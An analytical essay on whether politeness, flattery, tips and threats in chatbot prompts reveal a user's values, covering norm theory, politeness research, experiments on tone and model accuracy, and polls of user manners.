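# Politeness, flattery and threats in prompts as evidence of what users value

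## What an assistant might infer from a user's tone

People instruct AI chatbots such as ChatGPT in ordinary language. Each instruction, called a prompt, has a tone, which may be polite, flattering, blunt, rude or threatening. Some users choose their tone because they believe it gets them a better answer, and tips to that effect spread by anecdote. Others write to a chatbot much as they write to anybody. An assistant that tries to learn a user's values from conversation has only the words as evidence, and these are often the same in both cases.

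Suppose a user wants help with a spreadsheet and writes, "Please, you're the best at this, I'll tip you $200." The assistant fixes the spreadsheet and receives no tip. Two weeks later, the same user asks it to draft a message to a contractor who has missed a deadline. The assistant could reasonably write a warm message that praises the work so far and offers a bonus for finishing by Friday. It could also state the agreed date and ask for a new date, or take a harsher tone and hint that the user may not pay the final invoice. The assistant has the earlier request on record. Should the "please", the compliment and the offer of money in it influence the draft?

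A chatbot that forgets each conversation mostly doesn't need to infer from a user's tone what they value, since any guess it makes is soon forgotten and the user reads every line before anyone else does. Newer assistants can remember and act. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a graduate textbook (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026), defines agents as systems that act, observe the effects and use that feedback to adapt how they act. It lists adaptation and identity among the reasons such systems need memory. When an assistant has memory, a wrong guess about the user carries over into next month's tasks. When it can act, the wrong guess also affects other people, such as the contractor, who gets the message without having seen the spreadsheet prompt. An assistant like this needs some idea of its user's norms, meaning the standards of conduct that the user holds and would want an assistant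 acting for them to respect. Asking about every norm would make the assistant unbearable, so it will have to infer some.

### Four things the tone could be evidence of

The spreadsheet prompt could tell the assistant something about any of the following:

- how the user wants the assistant to speak to them (a user who writes warmly may want warmth back, or may just want the spreadsheet)
- how the user thinks one should treat people
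- how the user thinks one should treat machines
- what kinds of pressure the user finds acceptable, such as praise, money, urgency or threats

How a person treats machines can easily differ from how they treat people. Someone who is always kind to colleagues may be harsh with software, and someone who thanks a chatbot every evening may bully the plumber. For the contractor message, the user's views of people and of pressure matter most. Their view of machines hardly matters, and their preferred style of conversation affects how the assistant hands over the draft more than what the draft contains. Unfortunately, the evidence comes from an exchange with a machine, so it bears more directly on the user's view of machines and preferred style of conversation than on the views that matter most for the message.

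*How to Do Things with Prompts* (Šekrst and Karlić, 2026) follows the philosopher John Searle in grouping promises, threats and offers as "commissives", utterances by which speakers commit themselves to some future action. "I'll tip you $200" has the form of a commitment whether the user writes it to a chatbot or a contractor, but only the contractor would collect the money.

### What counts as a norm

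The word "norm" covers several things, and an assistant that looks for a user's norms needs to know which of them it has found. In *The Rules We Live By*, the opening chapter of *The Grammar of Society*, Cristina Bicchieri (2006) defines a social norm by what people believe and prefer. Her definition concerns types of situation in which people's interests conflict but all of them could gain by cooperating. A behavioural rule for such a situation is a social norm in a population if enough members both know that the rule exists and applies there, and prefer to follow it provided they believe that (a) enough people in the population follow it and (b) enough people in the population expect them to follow it. Some people need a stronger version of (b), in which the others also want them to conform and may reward or punish them.

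The preference is thus conditional, and these people would no longer want to follow the rule if they came to believe that others had dropped it or no longer expected anything of them. The definition also separates the norm from the conduct. Bicchieri cites the anthropologist Colin Turnbull's report on the Ik, starving hunter-gatherers who repaired leaking roofs at night so that no neighbour could offer help and create a debt. A norm of reciprocity governed their lives, though an observer would rarely have seen anyone reciprocate.

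A personal moral rule differs from this because it is, at least in principle, unconditional. On Bicchieri's account, someone who thinks killing is wrong thinks so regardless of what other people do, though she grants in a footnote that extreme surroundings can weaken even this commitment. A mere means to an end differs from both. When people say that drivers "ought to" keep to the right, they often mean only that anyone who wants to stay alive had better do it. Bicchieri calls this a prudential "ought", which means that you ought to take an action if it is the best available way to reach a goal you have.

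A user might say "please" to a chatbot because they believe it gets better answers, because they are following a social norm, or because they hold a moral rule of courtesy towards everything that talks. A user with the first reason should drop the belief if given good evidence that the word makes no difference. A user following a social norm should say it less once they learn that hardly anyone else does or cares. A user with the moral rule would keep it after learning both facts.

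A social norm can govern how people treat a chatbot, even though the other party is a program. Bicchieri, writing long before chatbots, remarks that it is irrational to resent a malfunctioning computer but reasonable to resent the seller who kept quiet about the defect, because resentment presupposes that somebody has violated a legitimate expectation. But the expectations behind such a norm can come from other people. A user may thank a chatbot because friends or parents think that decent people do.

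Her first condition also matters for the contractor. Norms attach to types of situation, and people disagree about which situations are of the same type. In her example, a norm of reciprocity may not apply if the gift was a bribe. So even if the spreadsheet prompt reflects a sincere norm, that norm is relevant to the contractor only if the user sees the two exchanges as the same type of situation.

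Then there is the missed deadline, which is just the kind of event that can switch a conditional preference off. Bicchieri works this out with the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. If both cooperate they get 3 each, and if both defect they get 1 each. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the cooperator gets nothing. A player who cares only about the money likes lone defection best. Two other kinds of player rank the outcomes this way:

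| | Benevolent player | Follower of a cooperative norm |
|---|---|---|
| Best | both cooperate | both cooperate |
| Second | both defect | both defect |
| Third | I cooperate, the other defects | I defect, the other cooperates |
| Worst | I defect, the other cooperates | I cooperate, the other defects |

Both cooperate as long as they expect cooperation, so an observer couldn't tell them apart, even though they disagree about whether it is worse to cheat or to be cheated.

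The fit with the example is loose, but the lesson carries over if the late job counts as a defection. A user whose courtesy follows a social norm may now feel released from it and want a stiff letter, while one who is courteous out of benevolence or moral conviction may want the same gentle tone as before. Both could have sent identical friendly messages while the work was on schedule. Bicchieri considers the objection that such distinctions are futile because observation often cannot separate the motives. She answers that the motives still matter and that better experiments could separate them. One such experiment would take people who cooperate when they expect cooperation and let them choose only between exploiting and being exploited. A contractor's missed deadline tests a client in roughly this way, but an assistant that has seen only the spreadsheet prompt does not know how the user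 responded.

### Face, requests and the word "please"

*Politeness* (Brown and Levinson, 1987) offers a theory of what a "please" or a compliment does. It compares polite speech in Tamil, the Mayan language Tzeltal and English, and proposes a universal model of the principles behind it, though linguists who study Chinese and Polish have disputed that the model is universal. The central idea, taken from the sociologist Erving Goffman, is "face", the public self-image that people try to keep up for themselves and for one another. *The Magic Word?* (Chalfoun, Rossi and Stivers, 2025) summarises face as having a negative side, the wish to be free from imposition, and a positive side, the wish for other people's appreciation.

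A request threatens negative face because it intrudes on the hearer's freedom to act. The speaker can repair some of the damage by not assuming the hearer will comply and by leaving them a way out, as in "You couldn't by any chance open the window, could you?" In the theory, the amount of repair needed depends on the social distance between the two, their relative power and the size of the favour. "Please" is an easy repair of this kind. In Šekrst and Karlić's example, it softens "Turn the music down" from a command into a request or a plea. Compliments serve positive face. The spreadsheet prompt contains a "please" for the imposition, "you're the best at this" for the wish to be appreciated, and then an offer to pay.

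In practice, the theory's three factors are poor predictors of when people say "please". Chalfoun and colleagues found 1,060 attempted requests in about 17 hours of video of everyday American and British conversation. Only 69 of them, 7 percent, contained the word. Rates hardly varied with status. Adults used it in 6 percent of requests to other adults and 8 percent of requests to children, and children used it in 10 percent of requests to adults, differences too small to be statistically significant. The size of the favour didn't explain its use either. Speakers used "please" mainly when the other person had already shown some unwillingness or was doing something that the request would interrupt. The recordings include only 15 requests between strangers, too few to say much about social distance, and typing to a machine differs from talking in person. Still, if the pattern holds more widely,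 "please" is at least as much a sign that the speaker expects resistance as a sign that they value courtesy highly.

A missing "please" is weaker evidence still. Locher and Watts (2005) argue, against Brown and Levinson, that much behaviour is appropriate without being polite or impolite, and that analysts should not judge from the outside which behaviour is which. The field has moved in their direction, and *Politeness and impoliteness* (Brown, 2017) describes a shift towards treating politeness as something people negotiate in a particular culture and conversation. "Fix column C" without a "please" may be ordinary manners between a person and a spreadsheet assistant.

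The assistant also has its own manner, so a timid, heavily hedged letter to the contractor may have nothing to do with the user's "please". In *Comparing human and LLM politeness strategies in free production*, Zhao and Hawkins (2025) asked 156 people and three large language models, including GPT-4o, to give feedback on performances of varying quality. The models relied too heavily on negative politeness, which is hedged and indirect, even where people preferred to build rapport. Zhao and Hawkins warn that this can strike users as cold or insincere. But human judges preferred the models' wording in 66 percent of comparisons, so the warning is still a conjecture, and these models are no longer current.

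### Tactic or habit

Courtesy between people is partly self-interested. The linguistics department at Lancaster University explains politeness as a reciprocal norm in which a threat invites a counter-threat, so speakers who protect the hearer's face improve their own chances of support. English-speaking parents teach "please" as the "magic word" that gets results. In *Issues in the Definition and Conceptualization of Politeness*, Dimitrova-Galaczi treats politeness as both a strategic device and a form of social indexing, a way of marking how people stand in relation to one another.

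A user's tone toward a chatbot can be almost entirely instrumental or almost entirely habitual. An instrumental tone is one the user chooses because they believe it will improve the answer. Habitual courtesy is politeness the user carries over from dealings with people, without that aim. One user might type "please" because an online guide recommended it, and another because she has typed it in every request since she was six. Some users are also polite because they think it is right.

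Šekrst and Karlić lean towards explaining the greetings and thanks in their sample of publicly shared ChatGPT conversations as habit, carried over from conventions between people. They argue that a blunt command cannot threaten a chatbot's face in a way that would make it less cooperative, so politeness is functionally unnecessary, though they add that some tests suggest rude prompts do worse. Their explanation is plausible, but they labelled the text of prompts, which does not show whether the writer hoped for a better answer.

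The writer may not know either. Bicchieri stresses that people often follow norms automatically. They match a new situation to similar ones they remember and do what is normal in those. The beliefs and preferences behind the behaviour may surface only when something upsets them. A chat window looks a lot like a message thread with a colleague, which could be enough to trigger the "please". She also notes that people mix automatic and deliberate behaviour, so one sentence can contain both. Perhaps the user in the example typed "please" without thinking, added the compliment half sincerely and copied the $200 from somebody's list of tricks.

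Each of these histories would give the assistant a different reason, or no reason, to write the contractor a kind letter, but the prompt reads the same whichever is true. What can an assistant learn about a user's norms when the reason for the tone is hidden?

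## Prompting tactics and what controlled tests of them show

In experiments, tone has little effect on average on whether a model answers correctly, but a change of wording can matter a great deal on a single question. Users can therefore form very different beliefs about which tone works, which makes it hard to tell whether their tone is sincere or tactical. If everybody knew that tone made no difference, nobody would choose one to get a better answer, and an assistant could treat every "please" and every threat as sincere in some way. If tone reliably made a difference, sensible users would all pick whatever worked, and their wording would reveal little about their values.

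### Where the tactics came from

The emotional appeal started in a research paper, *Large Language Models Understand and Can Be Enhanced by Emotional Stimuli* (2023), in which Li, Wang and colleagues wrote eleven sentences to put at the end of a prompt, such as "This is very important to my career". They drew on psychological theories of motivation, so some of the sentences are about how others will see the model's work and some are about believing in its abilities. They called the method EmotionPrompt, tested it on 45 tasks with six language models, including ChatGPT and GPT-4, and reported relative improvements of 8 percent on one collection of tasks and 115 percent on another.

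The average gain on the first collection was small. The six models together scored 51.65 percent with the original prompts and 51.98 percent with the emotional prompts, averaged over all eleven sentences. The score reached 55.24 percent only when the researchers picked the best-scoring sentences after seeing the results. A gain is hard to avoid when picking the best of eleven sentences this way, even if the sentences only change which answers are wrong. When the prompts also contained five worked examples, the average gain was larger, about 2 points.

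The second collection uses a scale on which 0 means random guessing and 100 means the level of a human expert. The six models averaged 10.16 without the emotional sentences and 10.61 with them. Relative gains can look enormous when a model starts near zero. Llama 2's score rose from 0.06 to 1.56, a 26-fold increase that left it barely better than guessing. With the emotional sentences, GPT-4, the strongest model in the study, did slightly worse on the simpler tasks when it had no worked examples and slightly better when it had them. Li and colleagues also asked 106 people to judge GPT-4's longer written answers, and they rated the answers to emotional prompts about 11 percent higher for performance, truthfulness and responsibility. The paper offers some support for the tactic, but far less than its abstract suggests.

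Tips, threats and hard-luck stories are prompting tactics that spread by anecdote. Offers to tip ChatGPT went viral in 2023. In May 2025, Google co-founder Sergey Brin said that "models tend to do better if you threaten them", a remark quoted in *I'll pay you or I'll kill you* (Meincke, Mollick and colleagues, 2025). A leaked prompt from Windsurf, a coding assistant, cast the model as someone who needed money for their mother's cancer treatment. The leak suggests that somebody thought the story was worth trying, but it doesn't establish that the company used the prompt in its product or that the prompt helped.

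Later researchers on politeness mostly dispute a 2024 study by Yin and colleagues, which tested prompts in English, Chinese and Japanese. *Does Tone Change the Answer?* (Cai, Shen and colleagues, 2025) reports that the study found impolite prompts generally lowered accuracy, extra politeness did not reliably raise it, and the best level of politeness differed between languages. *Mind Your Tone* (Dobariya and Kumar, 2025) gives some of the study's figures. With GPT-4, the rudest of eight politeness levels scored 76.47 percent and the politest 75.82. The worst score (73.86) and the best (79.09) came from adjacent levels, three and four. This pattern is easier to explain if accuracy varies with any change in wording than if politeness drives it. However, two older models, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, did answer less accurately when the prompt called them a scumbag.

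### The Wharton test of tips and threats

Meincke and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School ran the most direct test of Brin's claim. They tested Gemini 1.5 Flash, Gemini 2.0 Flash, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and o4-mini on two sets of hard multiple-choice questions. The first, GPQA Diamond, has 198 questions in biology, physics and chemistry. People with a PhD in the relevant field score about 65 percent on it, and skilled outsiders with full access to the web score 34 percent. The second was 100 engineering questions from MMLU-Pro, which offers ten answers to each question, so guesses are rarely right.

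Each model saw each question in nine versions:

- the question with nothing added
- "This is very important to my career!"
- a threat to kick a puppy if the answer is wrong
- a threat to punch the model
- a threat to report it to HR
- a tip of a thousand dollars for a correct answer
- a tip of a trillion dollars
- an email, supposedly between two colleagues, which warns that the model must answer correctly in all of 100 trials or face shutdown and replacement
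- a version of the cancer story, with a payment of $1 billion for good work

A model can give different answers to the same question, so the researchers asked each question 25 times for every combination of model and wording. Each combination produced 4,950 answers on GPQA and 2,500 on the engineering questions.

On average, the altered prompts changed scores very little. Comparing the eight altered versions with the plain prompt in five models gives 40 comparisons per question set. On GPQA, five of the 40 differences were statistically significant, all in the two Gemini models, and the effects were small. Chance alone would produce about two at the usual 5 percent threshold. On the engineering questions, ten were significant, nearly all in the Gemini models. The email caused some of the sharpest drops because the Gemini models responded to it and neglected the question. Only the cancer story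 produced a notable gain, raising Gemini 2.0 Flash's score on the engineering questions by close to 10 points. No other model improved comparably, and Meincke and colleagues treat the gain as a quirk of Gemini 2.0 Flash. They advise writing simple, clear instructions.

Scores on single questions changed much more, rising by up to 36 points and falling by up to 35. Some of this is probably luck. Each wording was tried 25 times, so a gap of 36 points is a difference of nine correct answers. If a model gets a question right half the time regardless of the wording, a gap at least that large in either direction will turn up in about one comparison in 65, and the experiment contained nearly 12,000 such comparisons.

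In an earlier report from the same group, *Prompt Engineering is Complicated and Contingent*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o each GPQA question 100 times per wording. One version began "Please answer the following question" and another "I order you to answer the following question". "Please" raised or lowered accuracy on individual questions by as much as 60 percentage points compared with "I order you", but the differences cancelled out over the whole set. A gap of 60 correct answers in 100 tries is far too large to be chance, so the wording did change the answers to those questions.

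But this is poor evidence that the model responds to courtesy. If it did, the courteous version should have done better on most of the questions where the wording mattered, but it did better on some and worse on others. Any rewording may also change an answer when the model was close to giving a different one. *Understanding Tone-Dependent Inference Cost in Large Language Models* (Kumar and Dobariya, 2026) cites work by Sclar and colleagues in which minor changes of format and wording moved accuracy by up to 76 points on certain tests. A 60-point difference on a single question is unremarkable by comparison and may have nothing to do with politeness.

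### Rude against polite

In 2025 Om Dobariya and Akhil Kumar of Pennsylvania State University reported that GPT-4o answered questions more accurately when the prompts were ruder. They had ChatGPT write 50 multiple-choice questions in mathematics, history and science, along with the answers. They put five kinds of opening in front of each question, from "Would you be so kind as to solve the following question?" to "You poor creature, do you even know how to solve this?" GPT-4o answered each version ten times. Its accuracy rose steadily from 80.8 percent with the very polite openings to 84.8 percent with the very rude ones. Dobariya and Kumar called the experiment preliminary and said they were not recommending abuse.

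A four-point difference on 50 questions amounts to two questions. The difference was highly statistically significant, but the test compared ten runs over the same 50 questions. It shows that GPT-4o fairly consistently handled a couple of these questions better in the rude version. Ten runs over one set of questions can't establish whether the same would happen with a different set.

Every question in the study, including the rudest, also came after a standard instruction containing the sentence "Please answer this multiple-choice question." Cai and colleagues later used the same instruction. Both experiments therefore compare insults with elaborate courtesy in prompts that are already mildly polite, and neither provides much evidence about the effect of leaving out "please".

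The two researchers then did something useful and kept testing. In a longer paper, Dobariya and Kumar (2026), in *Mind Your Tone*, reran the 50 questions in February 2026 and added 570 questions from MMLU, a standard exam for language models that covers 57 subjects. A third study, from July 2026, used 570 MMLU questions again, but with new openings and an instruction to reason step by step. These are GPT-4o's scores, in percent, in all four experiments:

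| Experiment | Very polite | Neutral | Very rude |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025, 50 questions | 80.8 | 82.2 | 84.8 |
| February 2026, 50 questions | 82.2 | 80.4 | 82.6 |
| 2026, 570 questions | 81.0 | 81.3 | 81.2 |
| July 2026, 570 questions with step-by-step reasoning | 88.5 | 87.8 | 88.2 |

The four-point advantage of rudeness shrank to less than half a point in the rerun. Very polite prompts did significantly worse than neutral ones in the first experiment but significantly better in the rerun. A company can change a model without changing its name, which may explain part of the reversal. Whatever the cause, the first result was outdated as advice for prompting GPT-4o within months.

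Threats at first appear to have larger effects in the 2026 paper, which used openings such as "If you don't get this question right, I will destroy you." On the 570 questions, they lowered GPT-5-nano's score by 11 points compared with a neutral prompt and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite's by almost 7. They raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's score by 1.3 points, the best result of any tone for that model. Flattery, with openings such as "You are the greatest of inventions humans have ever developed", made little difference to GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash but lowered GPT-5-nano's score by 4 points and Flash Lite's by 10.

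Dobariya and Kumar offer an explanation. Perhaps tone steers a model into different modes of reasoning, so that a threat makes Gemini 2.5 Flash think harder, while GPT-5-nano takes it for an attempt at misuse and spends its effort on safety checks. They call this speculative, and their next study gives little reason to believe it. Subtracting each model's neutral score from its score under threat gives these differences in percentage points:

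| Model | 570 questions, first test | 570 questions with step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −2.1 | +0.9 |
| GPT-5-nano | −11.1 | +0.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +1.3 | −1.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | −6.7 | −1.2 |

In the second test, the threat's effect changed sign in three of the four models. GPT-5-nano's large loss disappeared, as did Gemini 2.5 Flash's gain, and no model's accuracy varied by more than 3 points across the seven tones. The same two researchers therefore reported opposite effects of threats on GPT-5-nano within one year. Too much changed between the tests to tell why, because the threat was reworded, the neutral version gained an opening sentence, and the models now wrote out their reasoning. Tone may matter mainly when a model answers without writing out its reasoning, since all four models did better or about as well with reasoning, and accuracy varied less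 between tones for three of them. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, however, it varied slightly more.

### Larger question sets and other emotions

Cai and colleagues suspected that 50 questions were too few. They took 1,446 questions in six subjects, three in the sciences and three in the humanities, and reused the very polite and very rude openings from the 2025 experiment. GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 4 Scout answered each version ten times. For each model and subject, they compared every pair of tones. Four of the 54 comparisons were statistically significant, where two or three would be expected by chance, and they did not correct for the number of comparisons. In three of the four, all in philosophy or law, rude prompts scored 2 to 3 points lower than neutral ones. In the fourth, very polite prompts scored lower than neutral ones.

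The direction of the differences is more informative here than the significance tests. In 36 comparisons involving very rude prompts, the very rude prompt scored lower in 27, higher in five and the same in four. The comparisons overlap, so they aren't 36 independent pieces of evidence, but the imbalance is hard to dismiss entirely. With subjects pooled within each domain, the largest difference was just under 2 points. The results suggest that insults may lower these models' accuracy by about a point. There is no sign that very polite prompts do better than neutral ones.

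*Do Emotions in Prompts Matter?* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) put sentences expressing happiness, sadness, fear, anger, disgust or surprise before questions from six tests, covering subjects from school mathematics to medicine and everyday social situations. The models were Qwen3-14B, Llama 3.3-70B and DeepSeek-V3.2. Most of the changes in accuracy were close to zero. They varied more on questions about social situations, where the user's mood might be relevant. Changing "I am angry" to "I am extremely angry" made only a modest further difference on medical questions. Sentences written by four graduate students led to the same conclusions as sentences written by GPT-4o.

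Zhao and colleagues then trained a small program to choose an emotion for each question. For every training question, they recorded which of the six emotions led the model to a correct answer, and the program learned to predict this from the question's content. Its choices improved accuracy more reliably than using any one emotion for every question, so differences between questions can help in choosing an emotion. But training the program took a large set of questions with known answers, each tried with all six emotions. A person typing into a chat window doesn't have this data and usually doesn't know the right answer.

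None of these experiments used a flagship model of 2026, and many used the small, cheap versions of their model families. Dobariya and Kumar suggested in 2025 that more advanced models might disregard tone, and some of their later results fit that idea. In the first test on 570 questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash varied by 1.3 points across the seven tones, while the smaller Flash Lite varied by more than 12. But newer models aren't necessarily less sensitive to tone, since GPT-5-nano varied far more than the older but larger GPT-4o. One could reasonably guess that tone affects the strongest current models even less, but these experiments can't confirm it.

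### What tone does to length and style

Most people ask chatbots for a letter, an explanation or some working code, and they judge the reply by how it reads. The prompt's tone has clearer effects on these replies than on answers to exam questions, although the experiments are harder to interpret.

In their July 2026 study, Kumar and Dobariya counted the tokens in each answer. Tokens are the word fragments that a model produces one at a time and that companies charge for. GPT-4o wrote 223 tokens on average after a rude opening and 291 after a flattering one. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite wrote about 2,200 after the polite opening and about 1,220 after the neutral one, or 44 percent fewer. Accuracy changed little by comparison.

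The openings differed in what they asked for as well as in tone, so a model that wrote less after a rude one may have been following instructions rather than reacting to rudeness. The rude opening was "Do not waste my time or give any extra text", followed by a demand to answer immediately, and the very rude one asked for no "useless commentary". Even the neutral opening asked for a single letter, while the polite one asked the model to read the question carefully. The requests for brevity didn't always shorten answers. Flash Lite wrote about 35 percent more after the rude opening than after the neutral one.

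Elsweiler, Elsweiler and Ziegner (2026), in *Cooking Up Politeness in Human–AI Information Seeking Dialogue*, studied whole conversations. They took 30 chats in which real people cooked a recipe with help from what they took to be an assistant, and grouped the users by style, from one very polite person to a large group who typed little more than "next". They then generated 18,000 conversations in which one language model imitated each style, plus an insulting one that none of the real users had shown, and another played the cooking assistant. They measured the information in the replies by having a model count separate useful facts, and checked its counts against those of human coders.

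With Llama 3.1 as the assistant, the terse user got 43 words per recipe step, the polite one 53 and the insulting one 63. The longest replies, at 70 words per step, went to a user who was moderately polite but asked many questions. The number of facts varied much less, from 1.9 per step for the terse user to 2.3 for the one who asked many questions. The other two models showed the same pattern in length, and the insulting user always got longer replies than the polite one. The polite user got 26 to 49 percent more facts per unit of electricity than the insulting user, depending on the model.

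These effects may not come from politeness alone. The styles also include how readily a user asks questions and how soon they move on, so an inquisitive user may get more partly because they ask for more. All the users were simulated, and the assistants were small models. Still, it is unsurprising that a chatty prompt gets a chatty reply, and users can see this in ordinary use.

The largest of the studies on style, *No Universal Courtesy* (2026), is also the most confusing. Mehta, Saxena and colleagues used the PLUM corpus, their own set of prompts, to collect 22,500 answers from five models in English, Hindi and Spanish. They gave each answer the average of eight automatic scores for qualities such as grammar, readability and how well each sentence follows from the last, but none of the eight measures whether the answer is true. They report in their summary that polite prompts improve quality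 by up to 11 percent, and that courteous or direct prompts work best in English.

For English, their tables support the "direct" part. A bare command such as "Explain quantum entanglement" averages 0.628 across the five models, and a condescending prompt, which tells the model that it probably doesn't understand the subject, averages 0.609. The two polite styles and a prompt that opens with "Seriously?" each average slightly under 0.60. The figure of 11 percent seems to come from a different comparison, between Llama 3's answers after a polite conversation and after an impolite one. All five models scored higher in English after a polite history, so the tone of the earlier conversation may matter more than that of the latest request.

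In Spanish, the challenging "Seriously?" style scored best with every model. In Hindi, an apologetic, deferential style scored best on average, though the best style varied by model. Mehta and colleagues attribute these differences to each language's conventions. They may be right, but the scores come from automatic tools, and human readers of Hindi and Spanish would need to confirm that the higher-scoring answers are better. A bilingual user who followed these results would be challenging in Spanish and deferential in Hindi, so it is hard to read either manner as an expression of that person's values.

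### How a useless tactic keeps its reputation

Most tactics, then, do little for accuracy. One might expect users to notice this and stop. Some simple arithmetic suggests that they wouldn't.

Suppose that threats have no effect, and that a model gets a certain kind of task right 70 percent of the time, with each try independent of the last. A user gets a bad answer, adds a threat and tries again. The second answer will be good 70 percent of the time, and when it is, the threat will seem to have worked. Users who got a good answer the first time had no reason to threaten the model, so their experience is left out of the comparison. A fair test would repeat the original prompt without the threat, but hardly anyone who is already annoyed will do that. Threats will also seem more effective as models improve. If the model is right 90 percent of the time, a threat after a failure will seem to work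 nine times out of ten, even though it has no effect.

The effect of a threat is harder to isolate in real conversations. A user who writes "That's wrong, fix it or I'm cancelling my subscription" has also told the model that its first answer was wrong. If the next answer is better, either the threat or the correction could be the reason, but the threat is more memorable.

Even a more careful user, who asks one hard question ten times with "please" and ten times without, could be misled. They may find a large, repeatable difference if the question is like the ones where GPT-4o's performance changed by 60 points. But politeness may have the opposite effect on the next question, so they would have to test many different tasks to learn whether it helps in general. If politeness changed a success rate from 80 to 82 percent, a user would need about 6,000 prompts of each kind to have a good chance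 of detecting it. Even an effect as large as GPT-5-nano's 11 points would take more than 200 of each, all scored for correctness, and people don't keep such records of their own chats.

Other people's reports can also mislead users, because people are more likely to post about a threat that was followed by a brilliant answer than about one that changed nothing. Published research can mislead a reader who stops after one paper. Such a reader could have concluded in good faith from EmotionPrompt that emotional pleas help, from the 2025 experiment that insults help, or from Yin and colleagues that insults hurt. This is an argument about what users are likely to conclude, not a measurement of what they do conclude. Even a sensible user could keep a mistaken belief about tone, because ordinary experience with a chatbot can't correct it.

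### What an assistant can conclude from the tests

A user's choice of tone depends on what the user believes about tone, whether or not the belief is true. An assistant that knows from the research that threats don't improve answers would therefore be wrong to conclude that a user who threatens it can't be trying to get a better answer and must be the sort of person who threatens. The user probably hasn't read the research, and may have heard from a co-founder of Google that threats work. Similarly, the fact that "please" doesn't improve accuracy doesn't prove that users write it out of good manners.

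Conflicting beliefs about which tactics work also make tone less reliable as evidence of what users value. Suppose two users have identical views about how to treat people, but one has read that models do better with encouragement and the other that they do better under pressure. The first praises the assistant and the second insults it. An assistant that compared them by tone would wrongly conclude that they have very different characters.

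The assistant also can't assume that users care only about accuracy. If friendly, talkative prompts get longer replies, users who like long replies have a good reason to write that way, and those who want short ones have a reason to be curt. Their beliefs about length may well be correct, since they can easily see how long a reply is. These users are choosing their tone to shape the answer, just as someone who offers a tip is, and the tests give no reason to think they are confused.

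Even an assistant with a long memory can't rely on seeing who drops the "please" after learning that it doesn't work, because users mostly don't learn this from their own chats, for the reasons above. Someone could type "please" for years in the mistaken belief that it improves the code, and their record would look just like that of a person who has never thought about it. To find out how common each kind of user is, one has to ask them.

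## What users say about their tone and how they write

Pollsters often ask people whether they are polite to chatbots but rarely ask why. When they do, most polite users say they are polite out of habit or principle. This is evidence against the worry that users mostly choose their tone as a tactic, but the polls measure tactical politeness too poorly to show how common it is. Recorded conversations show that people write far less politely than most of the polls suggest, but they rarely reveal people's reasons for their tone.

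### The reasons people give

Future, the company that owns the technology site TechRadar, surveyed 510 people in the US and 518 in the UK in December 2024. About half of them used AI. According to TechRadar's *Are you polite to ChatGPT?*, 67 percent of the American users and 71 percent of the British ones said they were polite to it. Of the polite Americans, 82 percent said it was because saying "please" and "thank you" is nice, whether to a person or an AI, and the other 18 percent said it was in case of an AI uprising. The British figures were almost the same, at 83 and 17 percent.

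In both countries the two reasons add up to 100 percent, so the survey apparently didn't offer "I get better answers" as a reply. Anyone with that motive would have had to choose between niceness and fear of robots. The survey therefore shows that niceness is a more popular reason than fear, but not how it compares with wanting better answers. Some people do have that motive, since the same article quotes an executive who calls politeness "a clever tactic" that can improve an AI's performance by up to 30 percent.

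The fearful group is also tiny, at about 30 Americans, some of whom were surely joking. Even for those who meant it, the tone isn't instrumental in the sense used here, because they hope the machines will spare them later and don't expect it to improve the current answer.

In June 2024, the American polling company Talker Research asked 2,000 Americans about their manners with AI, voice assistants and automated services, and 44 percent described themselves as polite. Of these, 68 percent explained that "it's just my way", which suggests habit, and 29 percent felt that everyone deserves manners, human or not, which is a moral rule. If each person gave only one reason, at most 3 percent gave any other, such as getting better answers.

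This is the best polling evidence that instrumental politeness is rare, but it isn't very strong. The published results mention only these two reasons, so the list may again have lacked better answers. The question also covered Alexa and automated services, where few people would expect a "please" to improve anything. And someone who has always said "please" and also thinks it helps would probably answer that it's just their way.

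In March 2026, Talker Research polled 2,000 American office workers who had used AI. TripleTen, a company that sells technology training, paid for the survey. Of those polled, 86 percent said they used "please" and "thank you" with AI, and 27 percent said they did so every time. Some gave practical reasons. One respondent thought AI was more likely to respond correctly to words like "please", even if the rest of the prompt wasn't that great. Another didn't want to "train myself to be rude even to a robot" in case it carried over, and a third hoped the robot overlords would remember them kindly.

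Talker Research reports that multiple respondents believe courtesy improves the output, but gives no percentage. TripleTen also has a stake in people believing that good results depend on how they address the model, and its own AI expert says in the announcement that "please" and "thank you" aren't superstitions. The sample was also unusual, as 60 percent of respondents described themselves as managers, executives or founders. Top executives were much more likely than staff to consider courtesy to AI important (78 versus 46 percent), so the 86 percent figure may be too high for office workers in general.

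The share of users who are polite to get better answers is therefore poorly measured, and these polls can't rule out either 3 percent or 30 percent. The belief that politeness improves answers has had plenty of publicity. Scientific American's *Please Be Polite to ChatGPT* says, citing the 2024 study by Yin and colleagues, that polite prompts can produce better responses. TechRadar's *I almost always say thanks to ChatGPT* mentions a journalist who removed the polite words from her prompts and thought the answers got worse, which gave her a practical reason to be polite whether or not she was right.

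### How many users call themselves polite

The polls disagree widely about how many people are polite in the first place. In 2025 the polling company YouGov asked more than 12,000 AI users in 17 countries how often they say "please" or "thank you" to AI. Khaleej Times' *'Please, ChatGPT'* (2025) lists the shares who do so always or often. They run from 55.5 percent in the United Arab Emirates down to 31.1 percent in Denmark. The US came second to last. These are the American figures from all four polls:

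| Poll | People asked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Talker Research, June 2024 | 2,000 Americans | 44% describe themselves as polite |
| Future, December 2024, in TechRadar | about 260 American AI users | 67% say they are polite |
| YouGov, 2025, in Khaleej Times | American AI users | 32% say "please" or "thank you" always or often |
| Talker Research, March 2026 | 2,000 American office workers who use AI | 86% say "please" and "thank you", 27% every time |

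Much of the disagreement probably comes from differences in the questions. Two of the polls asked people to describe themselves, and most people like to think of themselves as polite. YouGov asked how often they use particular words, so they were less likely to rely on their general opinion of themselves. Its 32 percent is also fairly close to the 27 percent of office workers who say they use the words every time. If these are the better figures, most American users are polite to AI only sometimes or not at all.

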